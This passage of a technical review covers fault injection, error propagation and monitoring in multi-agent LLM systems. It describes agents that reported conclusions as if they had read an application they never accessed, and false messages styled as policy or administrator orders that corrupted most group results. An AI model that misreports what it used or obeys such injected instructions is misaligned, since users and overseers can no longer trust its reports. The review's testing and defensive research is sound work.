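Without protection, the system repeated every alert and ticket update. It didn't repeat any change of case status, because the target allowed each change only if the case still had its previous status. A payment service can use a similar check, paying an invoice only if it is still unpaid.

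In the second set-up, no action happened twice, but the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. This follows partly from Xu's design, which reports an unfinished action as ambiguous instead of sending it again. A service that returns the original confirmation when it receives a repeated key could settle many such cases. But the orchestrator may have lost the key in a crash, or the service may have deleted it. Settling the case then requires looking up the payment, which is called reconciliation. Xu's complete system does this automatically and leaves the action open if the target can't provide an answer.

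With these protections, the complete system carried out about 42 operations per second on Linux, compared with 319 without them. It also marked an action as finished only if it could save evidence of it, so when Xu injected faults into the evidence-saving step, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The study reuses 24 constructed cases on software that Xu's own team built, so the exact counts won't carry over to real payment services. The distinction between preventing a second payment and knowing about the first should apply much more widely.

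### Successful calls in failed workflows

A workflow can fail even if every call succeeds. Some of Gupta's customer support agents closed tickets that they should have escalated. The tool closed the tickets as requested, so neither its replies nor the calls' statuses showed a problem.

An agent can also complete a task using the wrong source. In one *AgentAbstain* (2026) case, testers removed a tool that agents needed to read financial-aid applications. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools, then reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. Checking each call separately would reveal nothing wrong, so testers also have to check whether the agent used the required source.

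An agent can carry a wrong value from one successful call to the next. Yang and colleagues gave agents tasks in which they had to look up a fact and use it in a calculation. When the tools replied correctly, the agents solved more than 98% of these tasks. When both tools returned plausible but wrong replies, accuracy fell to between 19.8% and 26.2%.

Correcting one step may not make the whole workflow succeed either. Woo and colleagues' notes did not measurably change results on Loud/Quiet, a benchmark that judges longer tasks by their final state. The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it, so Wang and colleagues define a stricter score that accepts a correct result only if every step was valid. For the pump order, a tester could compare the supplier's current price, the order and the bank's record of transfers, and fail the run if any of them disagree.

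## Injecting faults into the messages between agents

An agent usually hands work to the next agent in ordinary prose. Suppose the pricing agent in the pump example writes, "PX-210 costs 9,000 US dollars per unit. The supplier only ships orders of 100 or more." If the second sentence gets lost, the purchasing agent still receives a message that makes sense and looks complete. A format check can catch a missing field in a tool reply, but it can't catch this omission because prose has no required fields.

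The receiving agent can also respond in more ways than an ordinary program. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents deliberately vague instructions. Some agents asked the user what was meant, some guessed, some recognised the problem but had no way to ask, and some did not notice it. A tester therefore has to check both whether a message arrived and what the receiver did with it.

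### Arrangements of agents and the faults on their links

In a pipeline, each agent passes its result to the next, so information lost early is missing from every later step unless an agent can look it up elsewhere. In a manager-and-workers arrangement, one agent assigns tasks and collects the results. The manager can compare the workers' results, but a mistake in its instructions can reach all of them. In a peer discussion, agents exchange messages until they agree or vote. They can correct one another but can also persuade one another to adopt an error.

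Real systems mix these structures. MetaGPT, a group of agents that writes software, has a hierarchy of roles, works in a fixed sequence, and keeps all messages in a pool that every agent can read.

| Fault | In the pump example | What the receiver might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | The quote never reaches the purchasing agent | That an expected message is missing |
| Delayed message | The quote arrives after the time limit | A timeout |
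| Duplicated message | "Order fifty pumps" arrives twice | Two identical requests, both possibly intended |
| Reordered messages | A corrected price arrives before the price it corrects | Often nothing |
| Truncated message | The minimum order is missing | Often nothing |
| Altered message | 9,000 becomes 900 | A suspiciously low price |
| Wrong role | The reporting agent's prompt tells it to place orders as well as check them | Conflicting duties |
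| Faulty agent | The pricing agent keeps inventing prices | Repeated errors, if it checks the prices |

Some network problems don't cause message faults. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network underneath a group of agents in 3,600 runs, and in 36.0% of them the agents saw none of the effects that the study tracked. When the network added a fixed delay, the agents saw a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Corrupting network packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text. Duplicating packets didn't duplicate messages, but software that retried a request did. An altered or repeated message in a real system is therefore more likely to come from the agents or the software around them than from a bad connection.

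### One injection from start to finish

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a fault injector. It builds on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what happens in distributed software. In the paper's two-agent example pipeline, a Planner writes a short plan for a programming task and a Coder turns the plan into an answer.

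The tester first marks a few places in the existing code, such as the start of each phase and each message, and runs the task without a fault to get a baseline trace. The tester then writes a rule and runs the task again:

1. The Planner's model writes the plan, and the Planner prepares to send it to the Coder.
2. The injector compares this event with the rule, which specifies the planning phase, the Planner as sender, the Coder as recipient, and the moment of sending as the boundary. Everything matches.
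3. The injector applies the fault, in this case a pause of 1,000 milliseconds. A different rule could drop or shorten the message.
4. The message continues to the Coder, which starts its work late.
5. The trace records the message in the same place as in the baseline trace, with extra fields that identify the fault:

```
llmmas.fault.injected = true
llmmas.fault.type = a2a.delay
llmmas.fault.spec_id = A2_A2A_DELAY
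```

The trace can also keep a short preview and a digital fingerprint of each message, which the tester must compare by hand to find where two runs diverge. A changed fingerprint doesn't prove that the fault caused the change, because a model's wording of the same message varies from run to run.

Seyedghorban and colleagues measured how much a delay grows on its way through the system:

amplification = extra running time ÷ injected delay

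The experiment ran 30 programming tasks five times per condition. In the two-agent pipeline, a delayed message had a mean amplification of 1.3. In ChatDev, a larger system whose agents design, write and test software through conversation, the mean was 59.2, so a one-second pause added about a minute on average. The median was only 6.6, which means a minority of very slow runs pulled up the mean. Delaying a model call instead gave a mean of 48.1 and a median of 13.9, so message delays were worse by the mean but model-call delays were worse by the median.

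They attribute these figures to a cascade through ChatDev's later conversations. But a delay doesn't change a message's wording, and ChatDev's conversations vary between runs, so some of the extra minute may be ordinary variation. The trial also tested only delays, although the injector can drop and truncate messages.

Traces of real failures don't label the fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) removed the fault labels from 275 traces covering five systems and ten fault types, then asked language models to identify the fault. The best model was right in 24.8% of cases. Giving the models a matching reference run helped with some faults.

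### Three larger experiments

Three research groups have injected a wider range of faults at different points between one agent's model and the next agent.

| Study | Where the fault enters | Systems | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentChaos | The model's reply to the agent | Four multi-agent systems and one single agent | Four |
| Jia and colleagues | Prompts, agents' outputs and message routes | MetaGPT, Table-Critic and Camel | GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 |
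| Zhou and colleagues | The message in transit | Three workflows built with the AutoGen framework | DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models |

AgentChaos intercepts replies from the model's API before the agent's software reads them, so the agents need no changes. It can return a server error, let the call time out, empty the reply, cut it off at 30% of its length, garble its characters or put it in the wrong format. Each of these six faults can affect text or tool calls, and can occur once, on the first three calls, on 30% of calls at random, or on every call. This gives 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 settings, and another 17 combine faults or place them at particular points in a run. If a truncated reply becomes a message to another agent, the sender has no complete copy to resend, as it would if the message had been cut short in transit.

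Jia and colleagues used 15 types of fault. They altered prompts to give agents conflicting roles or contradictory instructions, had GPT-5-mini rewrite agents' outputs to add errors, and changed where messages went. MetaGPT received 164 programming tasks, Table-Critic 400 questions about tables, and Camel, a pair of agents, 251 shopping tasks on a simulated website. With two models and one run per task and fault, this makes at most about 20,500 runs with faults. Their robustness score is

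RS = tasks completed with the fault ÷ tasks completed without it

Each task ran once per condition, so RS also drops when an agent that succeeded by luck fails on the second run. This matters most for Camel, which completed only 33% to 38% of its tasks without faults.

Zhou and colleagues made more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks, including website administration, bug fixing and office work. They repeated each combination of task, workflow, model and condition three times and matched every faulted run with a clean one. Both kinds of run passed through the same injection software, which left the messages in clean runs unchanged. In the main experiment, 15,882 of 16,200 planned faults reached their target, and 80.2% of the runs with those faults failed. The analysis excludes the other 318 runs, which ended before the fault could occur.

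To separate the damage done by faults from failures that would have happened anyway, they calculate

loss = faulted runs that failed although the clean run succeeded ÷ faulted runs whose clean run succeeded

For many tasks, a run passed only if the answer was correct and the expected evidence had reached the deciding agent, so some of these failures still ended with a correct answer. One run gave the right answer but counted as a failure because three required evidence fields had been lost on the way. The failure rates therefore overstate how often users would receive a wrong answer.

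### Which faults do the most harm

In AgentChaos, truncated replies lowered the success rate more than server errors and timeouts did, because the agents' software detected the errors and timeouts and retried. MapCoder was the system affected most. Its success rate fell by up to 49 percentage points averaged over all fault settings, up to 62 points when the fault hit every model call, and up to 86 points when faults were combined.

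Jia and colleagues found that corrupted instructions did the most harm. The table shows the robustness scores of two of their systems, with a range where the two models' scores differed.

| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent must trust another agent that makes errors | 0% | 6–71% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | 14% at most | 17–41% |
| Conflicting roles in one prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
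| Plan that can't be carried out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

The wide range in the first row comes from the choice of model. Table-Critic has a judge that reviews each answer and sends faulty ones back for revision. The injector instructed this judge to trust every answer unconditionally and then put errors into the answers. The system kept 6.3% of its successes with GPT-5 and 70.6% with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5 obeyed the corrupted instruction, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often ignored it. A model that ignores bad instructions may also ignore good ones, so this result is a poor reason to choose the weaker model. A developer could instead put the check in ordinary code, where a corrupted prompt can't switch it off.

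The faults in the last row were harmless because MetaGPT's software filters out such messages before an agent reads them, so these results reveal little about how agents would handle them. A system without such a filter could perform much worse.

Zhou and colleagues found that the worst fault depends on the task. In one workflow, altered content caused 99.6% of online shopping runs to fail but 3.1% of bug-fixing runs. Missing content caused 53.0% of the shopping runs and all of the bug-fixing runs to fail. The bug-fixing tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, and a partial message could leave it out. In the shopping tasks, a run could fail even after the agent completed the purchase correctly, because a later fault changed the evidence of the purchase.

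The timing of the fault matters too. In the website administration tasks, the worker agent consulted the site repeatedly, so when the injector removed one observation, the agent often got the information from a later one. In a matched set of 110 runs with one model, the agent received a later table of data in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs without a later table all failed. When the injector instead removed the message passing the finished evidence to the next agent, all 110 runs failed, because no agent consulted the site again.

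### How many failures were silent

Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failed runs. In 1,722 of them (20.7%), the workflow continued without any immediate sign of trouble.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Partial content | 76.2% |
| Altered content | 26.3% |
| Old message replayed | 10.0% |
| Lost request to a worker | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

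Partial messages accounted for about 70% of the silent failures. The overall figure of 20.7% depends on how often the testers injected each type of fault, so it doesn't estimate how many failures are silent in ordinary use.

AgentChaos reports a similar pattern but gives no count of silent failures. Empty and truncated replies looked like valid output and passed from one agent to the next. Truncation did the most damage, but attempts to diagnose it from the output were right only 4.3% of the time.

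Jia and colleagues measure how often a system responds to a fault, which is harder to interpret. They report a response in the models' reasoning in every run with an injected false fact. But with DeepSeek-V3, MetaGPT completed only 23.3% of the tasks it had completed without the false facts, so a response evidently doesn't mean an agent recognised the error.

### Whether the early ranking of arrangements holds

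Before these studies, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced mistakes into agents' responses in six systems and on four kinds of task, in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. The most resilient arrangement was a hierarchy in which one agent directs two others that also exchange messages with each other. Its performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for the other two arrangements. In the same year, Owotogbe, who later worked on MCP-Injector, proposed applying chaos engineering to groups of language-model agents.

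Other early work borrowed the concept of a Byzantine fault from distributed computing, in which a faulty participant may send arbitrary or conflicting messages. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of language-model agents withstood such participants better than groups of traditional software agents in several network arrangements. It also proposed giving more weight to messages from agents with higher measured confidence.

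Later tests by Zhou and colleagues don't confirm that a hierarchy is generally the safest arrangement. Their hierarchical workflow succeeded in 3.2% of faulted runs and their pipeline in 3.3%. However, their hierarchy has only a supervisor and one worker, so it lacks the exchange between B and C that may have protected the earlier hierarchy.

A third workflow, called Flat, succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs. It is the same pipeline with an extra route that takes the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent, not a peer discussion as the name might suggest. The injector altered the message on the main route and normally left the copy on the extra route intact. When the evidence was lost on the main route, Flat's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than either of the other workflows'. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence, the advantage was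 below 0.7 points. The experiment is good evidence for adding an independent second route, but not for flat organisations in general.

On the same set of faulted runs, switching to Flat rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching to another model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%.

AgentChaos also compares arrangements. The table shows by how many percentage points faults lowered the success rate on a set of programming tasks.

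| System | Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Evolutionary | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

AgentChaos claims that the ranking is identical for all four models, but its figures contradict this. The pipeline always loses the most, but the order of the others changes. EvoMAC loses the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models.

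The results from Jia and colleagues also favour a system that reviews its work over one that passes it straight on. However, Table-Critic answered questions about tables while MetaGPT wrote programs, so part of the difference may come from the tasks.

A group's arrangement may also matter less than how many of its agents receive the error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six arrangements with three models in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They put factual errors either into the input that all agents shared or into one agent's input. Averaged over the arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points with the shared error, depending on the model, and by only about 2 to 4 points with the local one. If every worker agent reads the same wrong fact, a manager agent can't find the error by comparing their answers.

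### Which protections helped

Ordinary software handled the simplest faults best. Jia and colleagues report that MetaGPT's filters caught every duplicated, looping or misdirected message. Its shared message pool also let later agents look up information that had been lost. MetaGPT's robustness score stayed above 90%, compared with about 67% for Camel, which has no such pool. These protections can't detect a well-formed message with false content, so the agents have to question it or another agent has to review it.

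Huang, Zhou and colleagues tested both options. One let every agent challenge the others' outputs, and the other added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. These methods recovered up to 96.4% of the errors made by faulty agents. But Jia and colleagues' experiment with the gullible judge shows that a reviewer helps only if its own instructions are sound.

Zhou and colleagues compared two protections in a separate study of 1,098 runs. Execution protection resends lost messages and suppresses duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the required information and gets the information again if it doesn't. Of 106 failures without protection, execution protection alone fixed 67.9% and evidence protection alone fixed the remaining 32.1%. Together they brought the success rate to 100% under all five conditions tested.

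Evidence protection was also useful when the final result was already correct. In one set of tests, Flat completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent accepted incorrect evidence. The check removed these errors without changing the success rate. In clean runs, reacquiring information only when the check failed took 13% to 15% fewer web requests than reacquiring it every time.

Even together, the two protections failed if the fault also affected the replacement message and there was no other route. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with and without protection.

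| Where the fault occurs | Pipeline | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
| First delivery and replacements | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

A replacement also has to come from a source that the error hasn't reached. In the original pump example, the pricing agent would give the same wrong price of $60 if asked to repeat its message, because it had already misread the currency. A new call to the supplier's price tool would return 9,000 US dollars.

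## Measuring how one error spreads through a group of agents

Injecting a fault shows what one error did in one run. To estimate how far other errors would spread, researchers build propagation models, which specify how likely an agent is to make an error, accept one from another agent, or correct one.

### Errors in a pipeline and in a branching group

This illustration uses invented numbers that don't come from any study. In a pipeline, suppose each agent adds a new error with probability e and catches an inherited one with probability c. Let qₖ be the probability that the output of step k is wrong, with q₀ = 0. An inherited error survives the step with probability (1 − c)qₖ₋₁, and if none survives, the agent may still add its own. This gives

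qₖ = (1 − c)qₖ₋₁ + e[1 − (1 − c)qₖ₋₁]

With e = 2%, the final output is wrong this often:

| Steps | No checking (c = 0) | Each agent catches 30% (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.2% |

Without checking, the error rate climbs towards 100% as the pipeline gets longer. If checks catch only 30% of errors, the rate levels off at about 6.4%.

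In many groups, an agent sends its result to several others. Suppose it has b recipients, and each accepts an error with probability a. One affected agent then affects R = ab others on average. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

With four recipients and a 20% chance that each accepts the error, R is 0.8 and the expected total is 5 affected agents. With a 30% chance, R is 1.2, and the error spreads to more and more agents on average until few unaffected ones are left.

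Cascade sizes vary widely around the average of 5. All four recipients reject the error in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases, so it often stops at the first agent, but a few cascades are much larger than 5.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

Both calculations assume that agents err independently, that is, one agent's mistake doesn't change the probability that another makes one. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of errors, both will miss a given error 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed, and the figure is 20%.

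*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) uses the same numbers to show that shared errors can also help. A task that fails if either of two agents is wrong fails 36% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they are always wrong together. Likewise, if the five agents in the unchecked pipeline always erred on the same tasks, they would spoil 2% of the outputs instead of 9.6%. Shared errors do harm mainly when a group relies on its members to check one another.

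Agents built on the same model share many errors. In one of Beaumaster and Schrater's tests, three copies of a model each had to infer something about a teammate, such as its preferred task, from its behaviour.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three are wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three are wrong, as measured | 16% | 9% |

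Claude Opus 5.5, the newer model, made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies were more often wrong together. When one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about half the time for GPT-5.4-mini and about four-fifths of the time for Claude Opus 5.5.

Using a different model as the reviewer helps only partly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates on four sets of questions. Errors had correlations of 0.73 to 0.91 between two answers from the same model, and 0.37 to 0.60 between answers from different models. Models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, and among more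 accurate models.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Different models can also fail together because they read the same bad evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations of up to 0.689 among agents running on three different models, and attributes many of the shared failures to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading search results.

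A tester can measure this overlap before choosing a reviewer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has two models each answer every question five times, then pairs each of one model's answers with each of the other's. Among the pairs with at least one wrong answer, it calculates the share in which both models gave the same wrong answer. It compares this share with a chance level, because nearly every model gives certain wrong answers.

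### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, follow a single false claim through a group. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or depends on it. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim by round t. Then

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

Here δ is the probability that an agent drops the claim during a round, and β is the probability that a message from an agent that holds the claim persuades its reader. The product runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The first term is for agents that keep the claim, and the second is for agents that newly adopt it. Reading messages from more agents that hold the claim makes adoption more likely. With β = 0.5, one such sender gives the reader a 50% chance of adopting the claim, and two give a 75% chance.

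The coverage S(t) is the average of sᵢ(t) over all agents. Xie and colleagues call it a false consensus when the coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

While few agents hold the claim, the equation is approximately linear, and the coverage grows if

βρ(A) > δ

The matrix A records which agent reads which. Its spectral radius ρ(A) measures how strongly the links feed messages back into the group. This radius is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers.

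To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials per arrangement. These are the results for three of the arrangements:

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way pipeline | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92.0% |
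| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98.2% |

The fitted curves typically miss the observed coverage by 3 or 4 percentage points, but a close fit was likely because each curve has two adjustable parameters and only four data points to match. An agent can also copy a codeword without believing anything. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of their own attacks with false claims, it typically missed by about 17 percentage points.

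The growth condition is less useful than the equation. In a one-way pipeline, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is 0 and the condition can never hold, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. If the fitted δ is 0, as it was for the hub, the condition holds for any β above 0. Xie and colleagues describe the ratio βρ(A)/δ as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. Comparing the fitted β of two versions of a system is probably a better use of the model than passing or failing a system by this condition.

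### Where the error starts and how it is worded

Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in groups built with six agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent adopted it in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents did. Some groups included a reviewer, which evidently didn't stop the claim. But the groups had only three or four agents, and the notice was in the first agent's instructions, so that agent had good reason to believe it. Errors that an agent makes on its own may spread less easily.

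In groups with a hub, an error spread much further when it started at the hub than when it started at a worker. With the framework LangGraph, a false claim planted in the hub reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker had an average infection rate of 9.7%. With CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A worker's error has to get past the hub before the other workers can read it, so a check at the hub protects more of the group than a check at any one worker.

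In a separate attack experiment, one false message entered the group during the task. A bare false claim seldom corrupted the final result, except on one set of maths tasks in MetaGPT, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the message presented the same kind of claim as company policy or an administrator's instruction, it corrupted 85% to 100% of the results in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a hub, so the arrangement alone doesn't determine how far an error spreads. β also depends on how the message is worded and how the framework handles it.

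Xie and colleagues argue that a false consensus becomes harder to reverse over time because later work builds on it. In the pump example, withdrawing the wrong price after the order has gone out would leave the order and the report in place. Their evidence is thin. When they intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the group had already produced an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of affected work. This shows that a later intervention leaves more work to correct, which is almost bound to be true, but not that the agents resist a late correction more strongly.

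### Stopping a false claim between agents

Xie and colleagues put a filter on the messages between agents to contain such claims. The filter splits each message into individual claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on supported claims and returns contradicted ones to the sender for rewriting. Depending on the mode, it either checks uncertain claims against a knowledge base or forwards them with a warning.

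| Protection | No false claim in the final result | Result also usable | Tokens per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| AGrail, which judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| Claim filter, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Claim filter, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost. AGrail often kept the false claim out of the final result, but usually left the group without a usable one. A tester should therefore measure whether the result is usable as well as whether the false claim disappeared.

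The filter has to block what it detects. When it detected errors without blocking or rewriting them, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no protection, and the group used almost five times as many tokens.

Some results were also weaker than the averages in the table. On LangGraph, the fastest mode kept out 58.3% of the claims presented as policy. The filter also used a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves, so a company without a trusted source for its own prices or suppliers couldn't expect the same results.

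In one LangGraph comparison, the filter's strictest mode lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final coverage from 80% to 4%. The growth condition still held because the fitted δ was 0, so a tester who relied on that condition would have concluded that the filter had failed.

### Chains that reduce errors

Errors don't always grow as they pass between agents. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 experiments in which agents revised one another's answers, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers gave every answer a hallucination score, the average of how poorly reference facts supported each of its claims. In chains of three agents, they define

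amplification = last agent's score ÷ first agent's score = 0.272 ÷ 0.422 = 0.644

A value below 1 means the hallucination score fell. However, factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The hallucination score is an average over claims, so an agent can lower it by deleting doubtful claims or adding safe ones, without correcting anything.

These results are compatible with those of Xie and colleagues. An agent that sees the original question has some chance of catching a claim that another agent made up, which corresponds to a positive c in the pipeline calculation. But it has little reason to object to a planted claim that looks like an official notice.

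Other researchers use "amplification" for different quantities, so each figure has to be read with its definition. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) divides the group's probability of failure by that of a single agent. It proves that this ratio can't exceed the number of agents if their errors are independent. It also cites measured factors of 17.2 for agents that work separately and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. Under the theorem's assumptions, a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares the error rates of a group and a single agent, and reports an increase of 4.6% for agents that work separately. Seyedghorban and colleagues measured a mean amplification of 59.2 in running time for ChatDev.

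### Predicting the final error from each agent's behaviour

Xie and colleagues fit one β to a whole group. Yu and colleagues instead measure how each agent responds to errors and combine these measurements into a prediction for the group. They run every task twice, once with an injected change and once without. A language model then scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs in factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to sources, and relevance to the task.

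Their model, REPA, describes agent v with two equations:

xᵥ(in) = Aᵥfᵥ

xᵥ(out) = Mᵥxᵥ(in)

The vector fᵥ holds the differences that reach the agent from the original input and from other agents. The matrix Aᵥ (unrelated to Xie and colleagues' A) describes how these differences combine in the agent's input, and Mᵥ describes how much of the difference remains in its output. Both are matrices because one kind of error can turn into another, for example when a false fact leads the agent to invent an explanation.

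With one kind of error and invented numbers, the calculation is simple. Suppose a false price changes the pricing agent's input by 0.5, and 80% of this change remains in its message. If 90% of the change in the message reaches the purchasing agent's input, and half of that remains in the order, the order changes by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the false price can also reach the order by another route, REPA adds the contributions. For the whole group, the predicted change in the final output is

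ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MBz

Here z is the change at the source, B describes where it enters, M contains all the agents' responses, and W carries a change from one agent's output to the next agent's. L is the number of steps in the longest route, and C selects the final output. Repeated rounds count as separate steps, so the sum always ends. Unlike the growth condition, this formula also works for a one-way pipeline.

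Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions with three Qwen models. For comparison, they fitted a direct relation between the source and the final output, ignoring the agents in between.

| Measure | Direct relation | REPA |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the measured results (1 is perfect) | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Average error of the predicted change | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

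REPA was good at ranking the conditions by how strongly the group responded, but hardly better than the direct relation at predicting the size of the response. The same was true across ten subject areas. For questions on photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82, but the average error was 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer could therefore use REPA to decide which arrangement to test first, but not to estimate how often an order will be wrong. The scores measure changes in content, and an answer can change a lot without becoming wrong.

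The scoring model also received information about the intended injection, with an instruction to ignore it. This may have made its scores match the injected errors too closely. All the agents ran on Qwen models, so other model families might behave differently.

The arrangement of the agents affected accuracy in these experiments too. When all the agents received the same factual error, the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where the agents exchange messages freely, but only from 34% to 28% in a feedback loop.

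REPA can also help find a faulty agent. It subtracts the deterioration that each agent probably inherited from others, then selects the agent with the most left over. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, REPA identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest local change. The disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is probably easier to trace than a plausible wrong price.

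They then used REPA to choose one agent to repair in groups with one or two disabled agents. Restoring that agent's original instructions raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% of an undamaged group. In another test, they gave retrieved documents to a single agent selected by REPA. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens and was clearly better only for the 14-billion-parameter model, the oldest of the three.

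### Detecting a cascade while it happens

REPA needs paired runs, which an operator doesn't have when a live system starts to go wrong. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that looks for cascade attacks during a run. It records interactions through messages, shared memory, tools and execution (what agents do when they run a step). For each pair of agents and each of these channels, it estimates how much the first agent's activity helps predict the second agent's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts.

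CASPIAN combines the estimates into a matrix of who influences whom and updates it after every turn. It then calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

The monitor enters a watch state when λ₁ and λ₁ + λ₂ both rise and g shrinks. The idea is that influence may surge briefly in ordinary teamwork, but in a cascade, separate patterns of influence also begin to reinforce each other.

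Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ rise from 2.0 and 1.0 to 2.4 and 1.8. Their sum rises from 3.0 to 4.2 and the gap g falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so CASPIAN starts watching. It can raise the alarm at once if it also detects a strong route through the group and either a sudden shift in the pattern or a spread of influence over several channels. Otherwise it waits for 1/g turns, which is four here, and raises the alarm if the watch conditions held in at least half of those turns and it detected either a shift or such a spread.

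As published, the test for a sudden shift adds nothing to this rule. A shift counts as sudden if the relative change in r, the ratio λ₂/λ₁, is larger than the decrease in g. The decrease in g equals the increase in r, and the relative change is that increase divided by the old r. Because the old r is below 1, the relative change is always larger, so every turn that meets the watch conditions also passes the test. Venkatesh and colleagues report that adding this signal improved detection, so their software may use the size of the shift in some other way.

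CASPIAN was evaluated on 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones, each run in four agent frameworks. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, it detected 79.0% of the attacks overall and 74.3% within five turns of the injection. A version that monitored only messages detected 61.2%, so the other channels contained much of the evidence. In AutoGen, the full monitor detected 86.8% of attacks, compared with 64.5% for BlindGuard, the best competing online monitor there, and 71.3% for a language model that read the complete trace afterwards. CASPIAN added less than 1% to the running time.

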